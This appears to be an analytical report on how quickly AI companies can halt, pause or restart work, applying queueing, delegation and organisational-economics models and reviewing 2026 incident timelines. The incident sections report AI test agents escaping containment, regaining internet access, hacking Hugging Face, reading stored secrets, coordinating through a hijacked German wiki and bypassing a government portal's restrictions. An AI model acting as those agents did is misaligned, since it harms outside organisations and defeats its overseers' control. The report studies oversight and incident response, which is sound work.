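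Radner's model understates the delay an AI company should expect, because its managers are interchangeable. Any of them can make any comparison, whereas Anthropic's policy requires the judgment of two particular people. Reports also take time to read. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, notes that each message in Radner's model adds a processing step, so dividing the work reduces delay but uses more of the managers' time in total. When new information keeps arriving, dividing the work may not even reduce delay, because, according to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, a superior cannot process current data while reading a subordinate's report.

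The best organisation for one urgent decision may not suit a series of them. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, compare small hierarchies working on the same task. One finishes in three units of time but can accept a new problem only every three units. Another takes four units per problem but can accept a new one every two. A company that must decide within hours whether to shut down one model would want the first design, but with that design it would fall behind if it then had to review every training job separately.

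There is also a case for gathering less evidence. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, modelled a firm that estimates the state of a changing market. A larger staff can combine more observations into a more precise estimate, but the market has changed more by the time the estimate is ready. If managers cost nothing, the best staff size shrinks as the market becomes less stable. This is a mathematical result about forecasting, not a finding about real firms, but a similar trade-off arises when a thorough incident report arrives after the situation has changed.

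### How busy chief executives are

The queue formula matters only if approvers are close to fully occupied. Porter and Nohria (2018), in *How CEOs Manage Time*, tracked 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each and gathered 60,000 hours of data. The executives had all attended a Harvard workshop for new CEOs, and their companies had average revenues of $13.1 billion. The executives' assistants recorded their activities in 15-minute blocks, day and night (Becker's Hospital Review, *How CEOs manage time*).

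Associations Now (2018) reported that on average the CEOs worked 9.7 hours each weekday and had 37 meetings a week, which took up 72 per cent of their working time. Most of their time alone came in stretches of an hour or less. Phone calls and written correspondence together took 15 per cent of their working time, according to CEO Update. IESE Business School (2019) compares the study with Henry Mintzberg's 1973 research, which had already described managers' work as brief, varied and discontinuous.

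If the 72 per cent applies to weekdays, these CEOs had about 2.7 hours a day outside meetings. A decision that needed 12 hours of focused reading would fill that time for more than four days, and the reading would be split into at least a dozen sittings if each lasted an hour. An approver with so little free time is likely to decide from a summary.

The study supports the assumption that chief executives have little spare time, but it doesn't show that their schedules delay decisions. They presumably made decisions in some of the 37 meetings. A CEO can also cancel most of a day's meetings when something serious happens, so an ordinary week's calendar understates the time available in a crisis. The averages don't describe safety officers or part-time board members, whose limits may be quite different.

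### Extra staff at the US drug regulator

The best evidence that more staff can speed up approvals comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before anyone can market it. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, in return for meeting review-time targets. The fees brought in $28.5 million in the 1993 fiscal year and $149.1 million in 2002.

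Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of staff funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or Congress.

Other researchers studied the effects of the 1992 law and its 1997 renewal. Olson, in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA*, credited the fees with making review 50 per cent faster. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, studied 662 approved drugs and found that the average time to approval fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Approvals had been getting faster before the law, and if that trend had continued, the average would have fallen to 20.4 months. They therefore attributed about 60 per cent of the improvement to the law, most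 of it in the first five years.

This rules out the idea that extra staff never speed up approvals, but how much of the improvement came from the staff is less clear. The law brought money and deadlines together, so comparing approval times before and after it cannot separate their effects. Carpenter and colleagues measured staffing directly, but the FDA did not add staff at random, and other things changed in the same years. Their figure also can't hold indefinitely, since at that rate about 730 more staff would have reduced the 1991 average to zero. Amdahl's law would predict the smaller gains after 1997, but Berndt and colleagues suggest that the agency had made the easy improvements first.

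The FDA's targets applied to its first full response, which could be a letter listing faults for the company to correct. From 1992 to 1997 the target was to respond to 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months. The agency generally met its targets, but only 14 per cent of standard drugs had final approval within 12 months. Researchers have also linked decisions made just before the FDA's deadlines to more safety problems later.

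Whether the drug results apply to an AI company depends partly on how much of the delay comes from analysis. Dividing a model's safety tests among more analysts resembles dividing a drug application among more reviewers. If testing takes most of the time, hiring should shorten the company's delay, as it apparently did at the FDA.

An AI company differs from the FDA in other ways, including who creates the work. Drug companies decide how many applications the FDA receives, so hiring another reviewer does not create another application. At an AI company, the analysts themselves create some of the approvers' work.

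The FDA also doesn't appear to depend on one person at the top. Berndt and colleagues tested whether approvals slowed down when the agency had no confirmed commissioner, which happened six times between 1979 and 2002, once for 664 days. They found no significant effect with one statistical method, but with another they found that approvals took 48 per cent longer, which they considered implausible. FDA officials and people in the industry doubted that the commissioner had much influence on routine reviews. By contrast, an AI company whose policy requires the CEO's approval could not carry on for 664 days without a CEO.

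The other difference is that the FDA took months or years over each drug, which was long enough to recruit and train people. A crisis that lasts a week will be over before a newly hired analyst can start work, though a company can move people from other teams or use AI agents for some of the work. The drug studies therefore give companies good reason to hire analysts before a crisis, but they are poor evidence that adding analysts during one will speed up decisions.

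### What a company should measure

To run these calculations on itself, a company needs five dates and times for every decision: when analysts began work, when they finished the file, when the request reached the approver, when the approver first opened it, and when the approver decided. It should use the final decision, since a quick reply asking for more evidence would otherwise count as a success. It also needs:

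- the number of requests each approver receives per day, in ordinary weeks and in past incidents, counting a returned file each time it comes back
- the hours the approver spends on each request, and the hours a day they can give to such work, both normally and after clearing their calendar
- the dates of board and committee meetings, the deadlines for papers and the items put off to a later meeting
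- the number of matters that analysts merge or settle without the approver

Timesheets help in applying Amdahl's law, but a company can also compare how long similar decisions took with different numbers of analysts. If two similar decisions took 32 working hours with three analysts and 18 with ten, then 60 hours of the work could be split among analysts, and the other 12 hours would remain however many were assigned. Real cases are never so alike, so a company should compare several pairs before it trusts the answer.

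The queue formula can help distinguish an overloaded approver from one who is slow for some other reason. Suppose an approver spends an hour and a half on each request and has six hours a day for them, enough to decide four. Over 20 working days, 54 requests arrive, or 2.7 a day. The formula predicts an average of about 0.8 days from request to decision. If decisions actually take about that long, the approver has only a little spare capacity, and a modest rise in requests will cause long delays. If they take five days, workload is an unlikely explanation. The approver may be waiting for evidence, another approver or a meeting, or may not want to decide.

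A company that has recorded none of this can start by counting open requests. As long as requests don't pile up steadily, the average number open divided by the average number arriving per day gives the average days each request takes. If 18 are open on a typical day and 3.6 arrive, the average request takes five days. Unlike the queue formula, this works regardless of the order in which the approver handles requests or how irregularly they arrive.

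The hours per decision are likely to be the least reliable of these numbers, because they can change with the workload. If an approver spends 90 minutes on each request in a quiet week and 20 minutes in a busy one, the records will show a short queue in both. The company should then calculate the approver's capacity from the quiet week and recheck what the approver signed in the busy one.

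## Finding where the time went in real incidents

A company with no records of its own can still learn from incidents that others have written up. In 2026 OpenAI published enough dates and times about its escaped test agents for readers to see roughly where the delays arose, though seldom who was responsible for them.

### Dividing an incident into four parts

Each part of an incident has a start and an end that someone could record.

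- Detection runs from the start of the harmful activity to the first alert, or to the first person who notices.
- Acknowledgement runs from the alert until somebody takes charge of it.
- Decision runs from there until somebody decides what to do.
- Execution runs from the decision until the action has taken full effect.

For each part, the review records how long it took and which person or team could have moved the matter forward. Approval was the bottleneck only if the matter was with approvers for much of the total time.

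The decision part usually includes time staff spent investigating before they asked for a decision, and only the wait after they asked is decision delay. If nobody recorded when they asked, the length of the whole part is an upper limit on the decision delay.

One incident also involves several decisions, such as halting a job, pausing other work, warning a victim and telling the public. Each needs to be timed separately, as does a decision to do nothing. If staff look into an alert on Monday morning and let the job run, and it does damage three weeks later, they made the wrong decision within hours. Counting the three weeks as delay would lead the company to speed up a step that was already quick.

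The time lost in the escape of 20 September 2026 is the easiest to divide into stages. OpenAI was training a research model on a search task that used a stored copy of the web when the model reached a public chatbot on the live internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have followed but failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

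That makes about 2 hours 48 minutes in all. Detection took at most 9 per cent of it and acknowledgement 2 per cent. The other 89 per cent is hard to assign. Staff may have believed that the automatic stop had worked, or they may have been investigating, looking for another way to stop the run, or waiting for permission. Approval was the bottleneck only if they were waiting for permission, and nothing in the published account indicates that they were. It would help most to know when somebody first realised that the run was still going. If that took two hours, the company had a second detection problem, and no change to its approvals would have helped. The delay was far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rule gives staff to rule out a false alarm, assuming the rule covered this alert.

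### The Hugging Face incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face has a much longer record. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report whose timeline gives many events to the minute, in UTC. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. OpenAI cut off their internet access, but they regained it on 8 July and began storing material outside the company on 9 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

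| Step | Start | End | Time taken | Who held the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the responsible leaders what a team saw in late May | About 26 May | Not done by 5 July | Over 5 weeks | The team |
| Decide whether to stop the test after an alert | 27 June | Not stated | Not stated | On-call staff |
| Repair the affected server and restart testing | 5 July, 19:50 | 7 July | 1 to 2 days | Security team and incident leaders |
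| Notice that something was wrong after the break-in began | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours | Nobody |
| Begin stopping the test | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | Incident responders |
| Stop all work on the main model involved | 20 July | 25 July | 5 days | Not stated |
| Find one more running version from the same model family | 23 July | 29 July | 6 days | Not stated |

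In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal server, and agents reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to the same message board. They traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking that test were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them.

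There is no sign that executives delayed either matter. OpenAI doesn't say whom the on-call staff advised, so someone more senior may have made the decision. Whether on-call staff should have the authority to halt is a separate question, because here they advised carrying on.

Responders opened a security incident on 5 July after the server failed, and they had a rebuilt server running in under six hours. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents were back on the public internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They approved the restart, or let it happen, without information that colleagues had held since May. A slower decision would have been safer if someone had used the time to get that information.

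Better analysis would have helped here, because somebody who connected the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage might have kept the test switched off. This case refutes the strong version of the claim, that extra analysts never help. It is also a problem for the moderate version, because this analyst would have given the leaders more to consider rather than less. The moderate version holds only where approvers are short of time, and there is no evidence that these leaders were.

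The longest delay in July was in detection, and faster sign-off could not have shortened it because nobody yet had anything to approve. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the breach. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been at least nine days before the actual alert.

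The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping the test, and spent part of that time tracing the alert to its source. OpenAI has not published when anyone acknowledged the alert or decided to act. Even if the responders had spent the whole time waiting for an executive, instant approval would have removed less than 3 per cent of the 205 hours between the first theft of Hugging Face's data and the first stop. But time is a poor measure of harm, because during those five and a half hours agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of its machines.

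If executives held anything up, it was most likely after 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face. By then, teams from across the company were reporting regularly to executive leadership. Responders had blocked the hacking test, but OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July. The decision delay was therefore at most five days, and possibly none. The report is also unclear about what was left to stop, because it says all workloads from the model's family were "reported shut down" by 23 July, although the 25 July order also covered derivative models.

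The version that turned up on 29 July exposed an execution problem. Somebody had already decided to shut the family down, and the delay came from not knowing everything that was running.

OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart when a model misbehaves. It would have little reason to promise this if everyone already knew. Some of the time in July may therefore have been spent working out who could decide, and that time would probably appear in a timeline as investigation.

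### The pauses and a withheld model

*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of OpenAI's first pause in reinforcement learning to late July, at most 11 days after the company linked its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't announce the pause until 18 August, four weeks after making that link, when the pause was already over. The announcement date therefore makes the decision look slower than it was. Nobody has published when staff first proposed the pause.

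Less work was also running during the wait than it might seem, because OpenAI had stopped a whole class of work in its research clusters "immediately" after the incident. If that order needed an executive's approval, the approval came quickly.

The decision after the September escape may have been faster still. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. If the wider pause began on the 20th, whoever made the decision took less than a day to stop some of the company's most valuable work.

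OpenAI doesn't say who decided on the pause, but the chief executive was very likely involved. If so, this is the best public evidence that people at the top can approve a pause quickly. They had a precedent from July, which may have helped. However, OpenAI may be counting the pause from when it stopped the first run, in which case the wider decision could have come up to five days later.

Restarting took 11 days. OpenAI had required proof that it had closed the gap, as well as further simulated attacks on the system. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the engineering, which included offline training environments and attacks on them by the company's own strongest models. Work of this kind probably took most of the 11 days. OpenAI has not published when the tests finished, so we cannot tell how long approval then took. Reuters' *OpenAI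 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, so timing the pause from news reports would give 34 days.

In September OpenAI also chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The public account doesn't show when staff proposed the release, who refused it, or whether the proposal reached an approver. A prompt refusal and a long wait look the same from outside, so the case can't show how quickly the decision was made.

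### How long OpenAI took to tell anyone

Telling outsiders and stopping the activity are separate decisions, and OpenAI was much less consistent about telling outsiders. The table lists the dates for 2026.

| Matter | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
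| Warnings before the break-in | Late May and 27 June | At the time, among some staff | Not stated | 26 August |
| Agents' use of a German wiki | May and June | Weeks before 5 September | Not stated | About 4 September, through outside researchers |
| Access to an Australian government portal | June | Not stated | September | September |
| Escape to a public chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | Not stated | 25 September |

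OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. On 6 July, the day after opening the incident, it had told the maker of the compromised server software about a flaw. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI had little choice but to disclose. Even so, the company was able to approve an embarrassing admission within a day.

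Disclosure took far longer in the German wiki incident. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reported that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits in May and June to DseWiki, a little-known programming site, apparently to coordinate with one another. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web. OpenAI already knew about the incident and had not disclosed it, according to Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that the company had known for weeks and kept the matter secret during the fallout from the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, citing Reuters, attributes the secrecy to OpenAI's leadership.

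If that reporting is right, this is the clearest case in which senior leaders were the bottleneck. OpenAI had detected the problem and needed only to issue a statement to tell the public. The reason for the wait is less clear. Leaders busy with one crisis may have had no time for a second, as the queue argument predicts, or they may have had time but not wanted another scandal. OpenAI acknowledged the incident about a day after the researchers' findings appeared in the press, so its leaders were able to decide once the matter became urgent. That fits both explanations, because an overloaded approver would also deal with an urgent item first.

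OpenAI gave another explanation, saying that it had treated misbehaviour by models "largely as a research question", to be written up in papers, and that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such events. There was no clear standard in law either. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but not this kind.

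Having more people look for problems did speed up this decision, because the two researchers made it pointless to wait, even though they didn't reduce the approvers' work. Analysts inside the company could have had the same effect only if they had been free to publish.

In the Australian case, an agent bypassed restrictions on a portal for Medicare statistics in June, and OpenAI notified the authorities only in September, TechSpot reported. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. The gap of about three months looks worse than the wiki case, but most of it may have passed before OpenAI discovered the incident. After July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, so it may have found this one only shortly before it told the authorities. If it found this one in July, somebody held the matter for weeks.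 We would need the date of discovery to know which happened.

The five days between the September escape and its disclosure are also ambiguous, because OpenAI published a technical account along with the news, and writing one takes time. A short notice on the first day would have separated the time needed to write the account from the time needed to approve it.

### The missing timelines from other companies

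In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations. Neither Axios nor TechSpot gives the time of an alert, a stop or a decision in these cases, so we can't work out how long each stage took. Anthropic's times would be especially useful for testing whether sign-off is a bottleneck, because its policy gives named approvers a larger role than OpenAI's does.

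Nearly all the usable evidence therefore comes from one company, OpenAI, during one summer and autumn, and most of it comes from OpenAI's own account. Its timeline is precise about what the agents did but vague about people. For example, it gives the minute an agent created an administrator account, but not the day somebody decided to shut down the main model. OpenAI has legal reasons to be sparing with names. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

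The cases are also a skewed sample. Most became known because an agent had done damage or outsiders had found its traces. A pause that executives approved within minutes, before any harm, would probably never make the news, and neither would a warning that an executive has left unanswered for months. Halts, which lower-level staff usually handle, are also easier to time than executives' decisions, because computers log when a job stops. OpenAI's timeline doesn't support the conclusion that executives are rarely the bottleneck, because the company left out the times that would show whether they were.

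## Choosing which decisions to hand down

A company that cannot tell how long its executives take to make a decision can still consider whether the decision needs an executive. Delegation gives a more junior person the authority to decide without asking first. This removes the wait for sign-off, but the junior person may have less knowledge or worse judgment than the executive.

### A sorting rule

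Three questions settle most cases. Can the company undo the decision? What does an hour's delay cost? What would a mistake cost?

A company should hand down decisions that staff can easily undo, even when delay would do little harm, because this leaves approvers more time for other requests. A decision should stay at the top if it can wait, nobody can undo it and a mistake would do serious harm. The hard cases are urgent decisions that nobody can undo, such as a report to the police. A company should hand those down only to named people and under narrow written conditions.

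| Decision | Can the company undo it? | Cost of an hour's delay | Cost of a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one run | Usually | Damage may spread | Idle computers, some lost work | Staff on duty |
| Pause a class of work | Yes, at a higher price | Damage may spread | Days of lost research | Senior staff on call for the first day, then executives |
| Restart after a halt | Yes, but harm may come first | Mostly money | A repeat of the accident | Executives or a few named senior staff |
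| Release a model | Partly if the company hosts it, no if others can download it | Mostly money, unless it contains a fix | Possibly widespread harm | Executives and the board |
| Warn a company under attack | No | Damage may spread | Embarrassment, legal trouble | Named security staff |
| Report a user to the police | No | Possibly lives | Harm to an innocent person | Named staff, under written criteria |

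Training runs normally save their state at intervals, so staff who halt one by mistake can resume it and lose little work. Halts can also be fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Waiting six hours for an executive would take more than 600 times as long as the stop itself.

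A pause is harder to delegate because it stops much more work. OpenAI admitted that the security work after the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A senior person on call could still order a one-day pause, which would leave time to reach the executives who must decide whether to extend it.

A reasonable suspicion is enough to halt a run, but restarting it requires better evidence, enough to judge that the suspicion was wrong or that the fault is gone. OpenAI's restart on 7 July, four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, illustrates the risk.

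Staff who switch off a model that customers rely on, or stop an agent halfway through changing a live system, may cause the damage they wanted to prevent. The case for giving many staff the authority to call a halt is therefore strongest for research runs and tests.

### Slow sign-off as a safeguard

Slow approval may protect a company from hasty mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, note that people are often reluctant to leave important decisions to one individual because they believe a group avoids some of the worst errors. Waiting also allows time for new evidence to emerge. Teams that expect a difficult review may prepare better or drop weak proposals themselves.

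This argument works for releases and restarts but not for halts, because a training run continues while staff wait for permission to stop it. Slow sign-off on halts keeps training on schedule, but it protects the public only if halting would be dangerous.

Even for releases, the protection comes from the time someone spends judging the evidence. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that spending more time on a decision may make it less fallible, but the extra delay may reduce its value. If a file waits five days for an approver's 90-minute review, the company could cut most of the wait without shortening the review.

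The argument also assumes that the people at the top are more cautious than the people below them, which may not have been true at OpenAI in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's agents escaped, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Executives feel the pressure of a release date more than most of their staff, so a company that lets only executives order a halt is relying on the people with the strongest reason not to order one.

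Concentrating decisions is also risky. Sah compares authority in a society to money that an investor divides among managers of varying skill. With fewer managers, the average return is the same, but the results vary more because one bad manager does more damage. If a single approver makes every safety decision, the company's safety depends on how good that person is.

### A break-even test

A company can check whether to hand down the authority to halt by comparing two amounts. It should delegate if

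hourly cost of delay × hours saved > added chance of a mistaken halt × cost of a mistaken halt

Suppose delay costs $50,000 an hour and letting the on-call engineer decide saves six hours. The engineer knows less than the executive, so the chance of a mistaken halt is 10 percentage points higher, and each mistaken halt costs $2 million. Delegating saves $300,000 in delay and adds $200,000 in expected costs from mistaken halts, so the company should delegate. If delegating saves only three hours, the benefit falls to $150,000 and the company should leave the decision with the executive.

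The two sides are equal when an executive takes four hours to answer. An executive who answers within two hours by day but takes eight at night should therefore keep the decision during the day and hand it down at night.

The hourly cost has to be an average over all alerts, including false ones. A dangerous run might do $500,000 of damage an hour, but if only one alert in ten is real, the average is $50,000. If only one in twenty is real, the average is $25,000, and saving six hours is no longer enough.

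Making halts easier to undo is likely to strengthen the case for delegation more than making engineers more accurate would. If staff can resume a halted run easily enough that a mistaken halt costs $200,000 instead of $2 million, delegation is worthwhile whenever it saves more than 24 minutes.

The test leaves out cases where the engineer lets a dangerous run continue and the executive would have stopped it. The company can limit this risk by giving the engineer the power to halt runs while letting the executive keep it too. Two people then have a chance to stop the run after each alert, provided the engineer still tells the executive what they saw.

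For releases, the test rarely gives a reliable answer. Suppose that handing down a release decision saves 48 hours at $50,000 an hour, or $2.4 million, and that releasing a dangerous model would cost $500 million. Delegation then fails the test if it raises the chance of a dangerous release by more than about half a percentage point. Nobody can estimate that chance that precisely, and the true cost might be far above $500 million, so the company should keep release decisions with executives and the board.

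### Letting either of two people stop a run

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining the judgement of people who make mistakes. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a junior manager and then a senior manager approve it. In a polyarchy, either manager can approve it alone. A polyarchy accepts more projects, both good and bad, so it does better than a hierarchy when managers mainly err by rejecting good projects and worse when they mainly err by accepting bad ones.

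The same reasoning applies if the "project" is stopping a run. Suppose two people judge independently, and each would stop a dangerous run with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.1. The last two columns show what would happen to 100 runs that set off an alert, five of them dangerous.

| Who can stop a run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a harmless run | Dangerous runs stopped, of 5 | Harmless runs stopped, of 95 |
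|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either person | 0.96 | 0.19 | 4.8 | 18.1 |
| One person, with no second reviewer | 0.80 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Only both together | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both people miss a dangerous run with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so at least one of them stops it with probability 0.96. Letting either person stop a run, instead of requiring both to agree, catches 1.6 more dangerous runs and interrupts about 17 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous run costs more than about 11 times as much as a mistaken halt, or roughly $21 million if a mistaken halt costs $2 million.

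If either person can stop a run, it continues only while both allow it. Letting many people halt a run but few restart it is therefore a single policy of requiring everyone's consent for the dangerous option. OpenAI has adopted something similar for its largest training runs. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the safety guidelines OpenAI published in September, the reviewers of a run's safety documents include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. Before they see the documents, someone outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer.

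OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts is less clear, because it does not specify whether the safety, security or research team can stop the activity alone. If each team independently had a 0.8 chance of deciding to stop a dangerous run, the chance of it being stopped would be 0.99 if any one team could act alone, but 0.51 if all three had to agree.

A company should limit how many people hold this authority at once. If ten people watch every run and each independently has a 0.1 probability of stopping a harmless one, together they would stop 65 per cent of harmless runs. It is better for many people to share the authority on a rota, with two or three on duty at a time.

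People should also require stronger evidence when they can act alone. Sah explains that a manager in a polyarchy should set a higher bar than one in a hierarchy, because nobody else will check a project the manager approves. Suppose two people adopt a stricter standard, and each now stops a dangerous run with probability 0.7 and a harmless one with probability 0.05. If either can act, they stop 91 per cent of dangerous runs and just under 10 per cent of harmless ones. One person using the original standard would stop about as many harmless runs but only 80 per cent of dangerous ones.

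### When the two judgements are not independent

All these figures assume that the two people make mistakes independently. Two people who look at the same dashboard, or who talk before they decide, will often make the same mistake. Sah warns of the "mutual contamination of information" when people communicate.

The more alike the two people's judgements are, the less it matters whether the company lets either of them halt a run or requires both to agree. If they always agree, the second person adds nothing, and both rules stop 80 per cent of dangerous runs and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If they are certain to agree on half of all runs and judge independently on the other half, letting either halt a run stops 88 per cent of dangerous runs and 14.5 per cent of harmless ones. Requiring both stops 72 per cent and 5.5 per cent.

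A company can make its reviewers less likely to make the same mistakes by having them check different evidence. If one watches network traffic and the other reads the model's written reasoning, they may miss different dangers. In the best case, they never both miss the same dangerous run, so together they stop every one. It also helps to ask for the second reviewer's view before they hear the first reviewer's.

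Requiring two sign-offs can result in less scrutiny than one careful reader would give, because each approver may rely on the other. The senior approver may only skim a file that they know a capable colleague has already checked, and the colleague may take less care because someone senior will look at it next.

### Approvers who sign what they have not read

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. A superior who succeeds picks the project the company would want. A superior who is too busy to find out accepts the subordinate's recommendation, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior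 still has the right to decide.

Subordinates who are given formal authority work harder to find good options because they know nobody will overrule them, but they sometimes choose what suits them instead of what suits the company.

Some invented figures show when delegating a decision is better than keeping it. Suppose the best option is worth 1 to the company, doing nothing is worth 0, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 0.9 on average. The subordinate learns enough to choose 50 per cent of the time if the superior can overrule them, and 70 per cent of the time if not. A busy superior learns enough only 20 per cent of the time. If the superior keeps the decision, the company can expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.56. If the subordinate decides, with the superior's advice where it is available, the company can expect 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. But if the superior learns enough 80 per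 cent of the time, keeping the decision gives 0.89 and delegating it gives 0.87.

Delegation therefore helps when the superior is too busy to study the question, but only if the subordinate tries harder as a result. Otherwise, the busy superior does very slightly better by keeping the decision (0.56 against 0.55).

Overloaded approvers at an AI company may already have handed over real authority without deciding to. If an executive nearly always signs what the safety team recommends, the team is making the decision, and the company is waiting for a signature that adds no judgement. Giving the team formal authority would remove the wait and lose little. Before doing so, the company should check how often the executive has changed a recommendation and whether those changes turned out to be right.

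Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement well suited to halting a run. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can review the decision later and reverse it. Reversal involves some loss, so the superior steps in only when the mistake is serious. At an AI company, the engineer would halt the run and the executive would decide afterwards whether to restart it.

The theory gives a reason to choose carefully who receives the authority. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing a training run on time would gain little from halting it, even if well informed. Security and safety staff are better candidates. OpenAI's September guidelines address the same problem differently, by making the senior leader of a run answerable for its safety documents and for the response to any incident, and counting this in the leader's performance review.

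### Piper Alpha

Formal authority doesn't help if the people who hold it don't believe they can use it. In July 1988 an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform. The fire killed 167 men, according to the energy secretary's 1990 statement in Hansard, the record of the British parliament. Oil and gas pipelines linked Piper Alpha to two other production platforms, Claymore and Tartan, according to SPE's *Process Safety*.

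Both platforms went on pumping oil and gas towards the fire, although their crews could see it. At 10.20 pm the pipes that carried gas from Tartan failed, and up to 33 tons of gas a second poured onto Piper Alpha and ignited. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, the crews "did not feel empowered" to shut down production without instruction from shore. But BTW Media reports that the operators of the linked platforms controlled their own shutdown. If both accounts are right, the operators already had the authority, and nobody needed to hand it down. They lacked a rehearsed rule, known to everyone, that a fire on a neighbouring platform was reason enough to use it.

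An immediate shutdown would have passed the break-even test by a wide margin. A mistaken shutdown would have lost some production, while every minute of delay put lives at risk. The managers may have seen it differently, since they would have had to answer personally for the lost production.

It is much less certain how many lives a quick shutdown would have saved. The linked platforms did not cause the first leak, and the large amount of oil and gas already in their pipelines would have kept feeding the fire after the pumps stopped.

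### Eisenhower's advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Under the sorting rule, the use of nuclear weapons is almost the last decision anyone should hand down, but President Eisenhower handed it down for specified emergencies. National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) disclosed that in late 1959 he approved instructions letting top commanders use the weapons in those emergencies without asking him. He did so because a Soviet attack might come too fast for anyone to consult him, or might leave him dead or out of reach, in which case his sign-off might never come.

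Eisenhower worried that someone might use nuclear weapons when he would not have wanted them used. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that he tightened successive drafts of the instructions so that nobody could take up the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The final instructions went to a handful of top commanders and listed the major attacks that would justify a nuclear response. The commanders' authority lasted only until they could reach the president or someone acting in his place.

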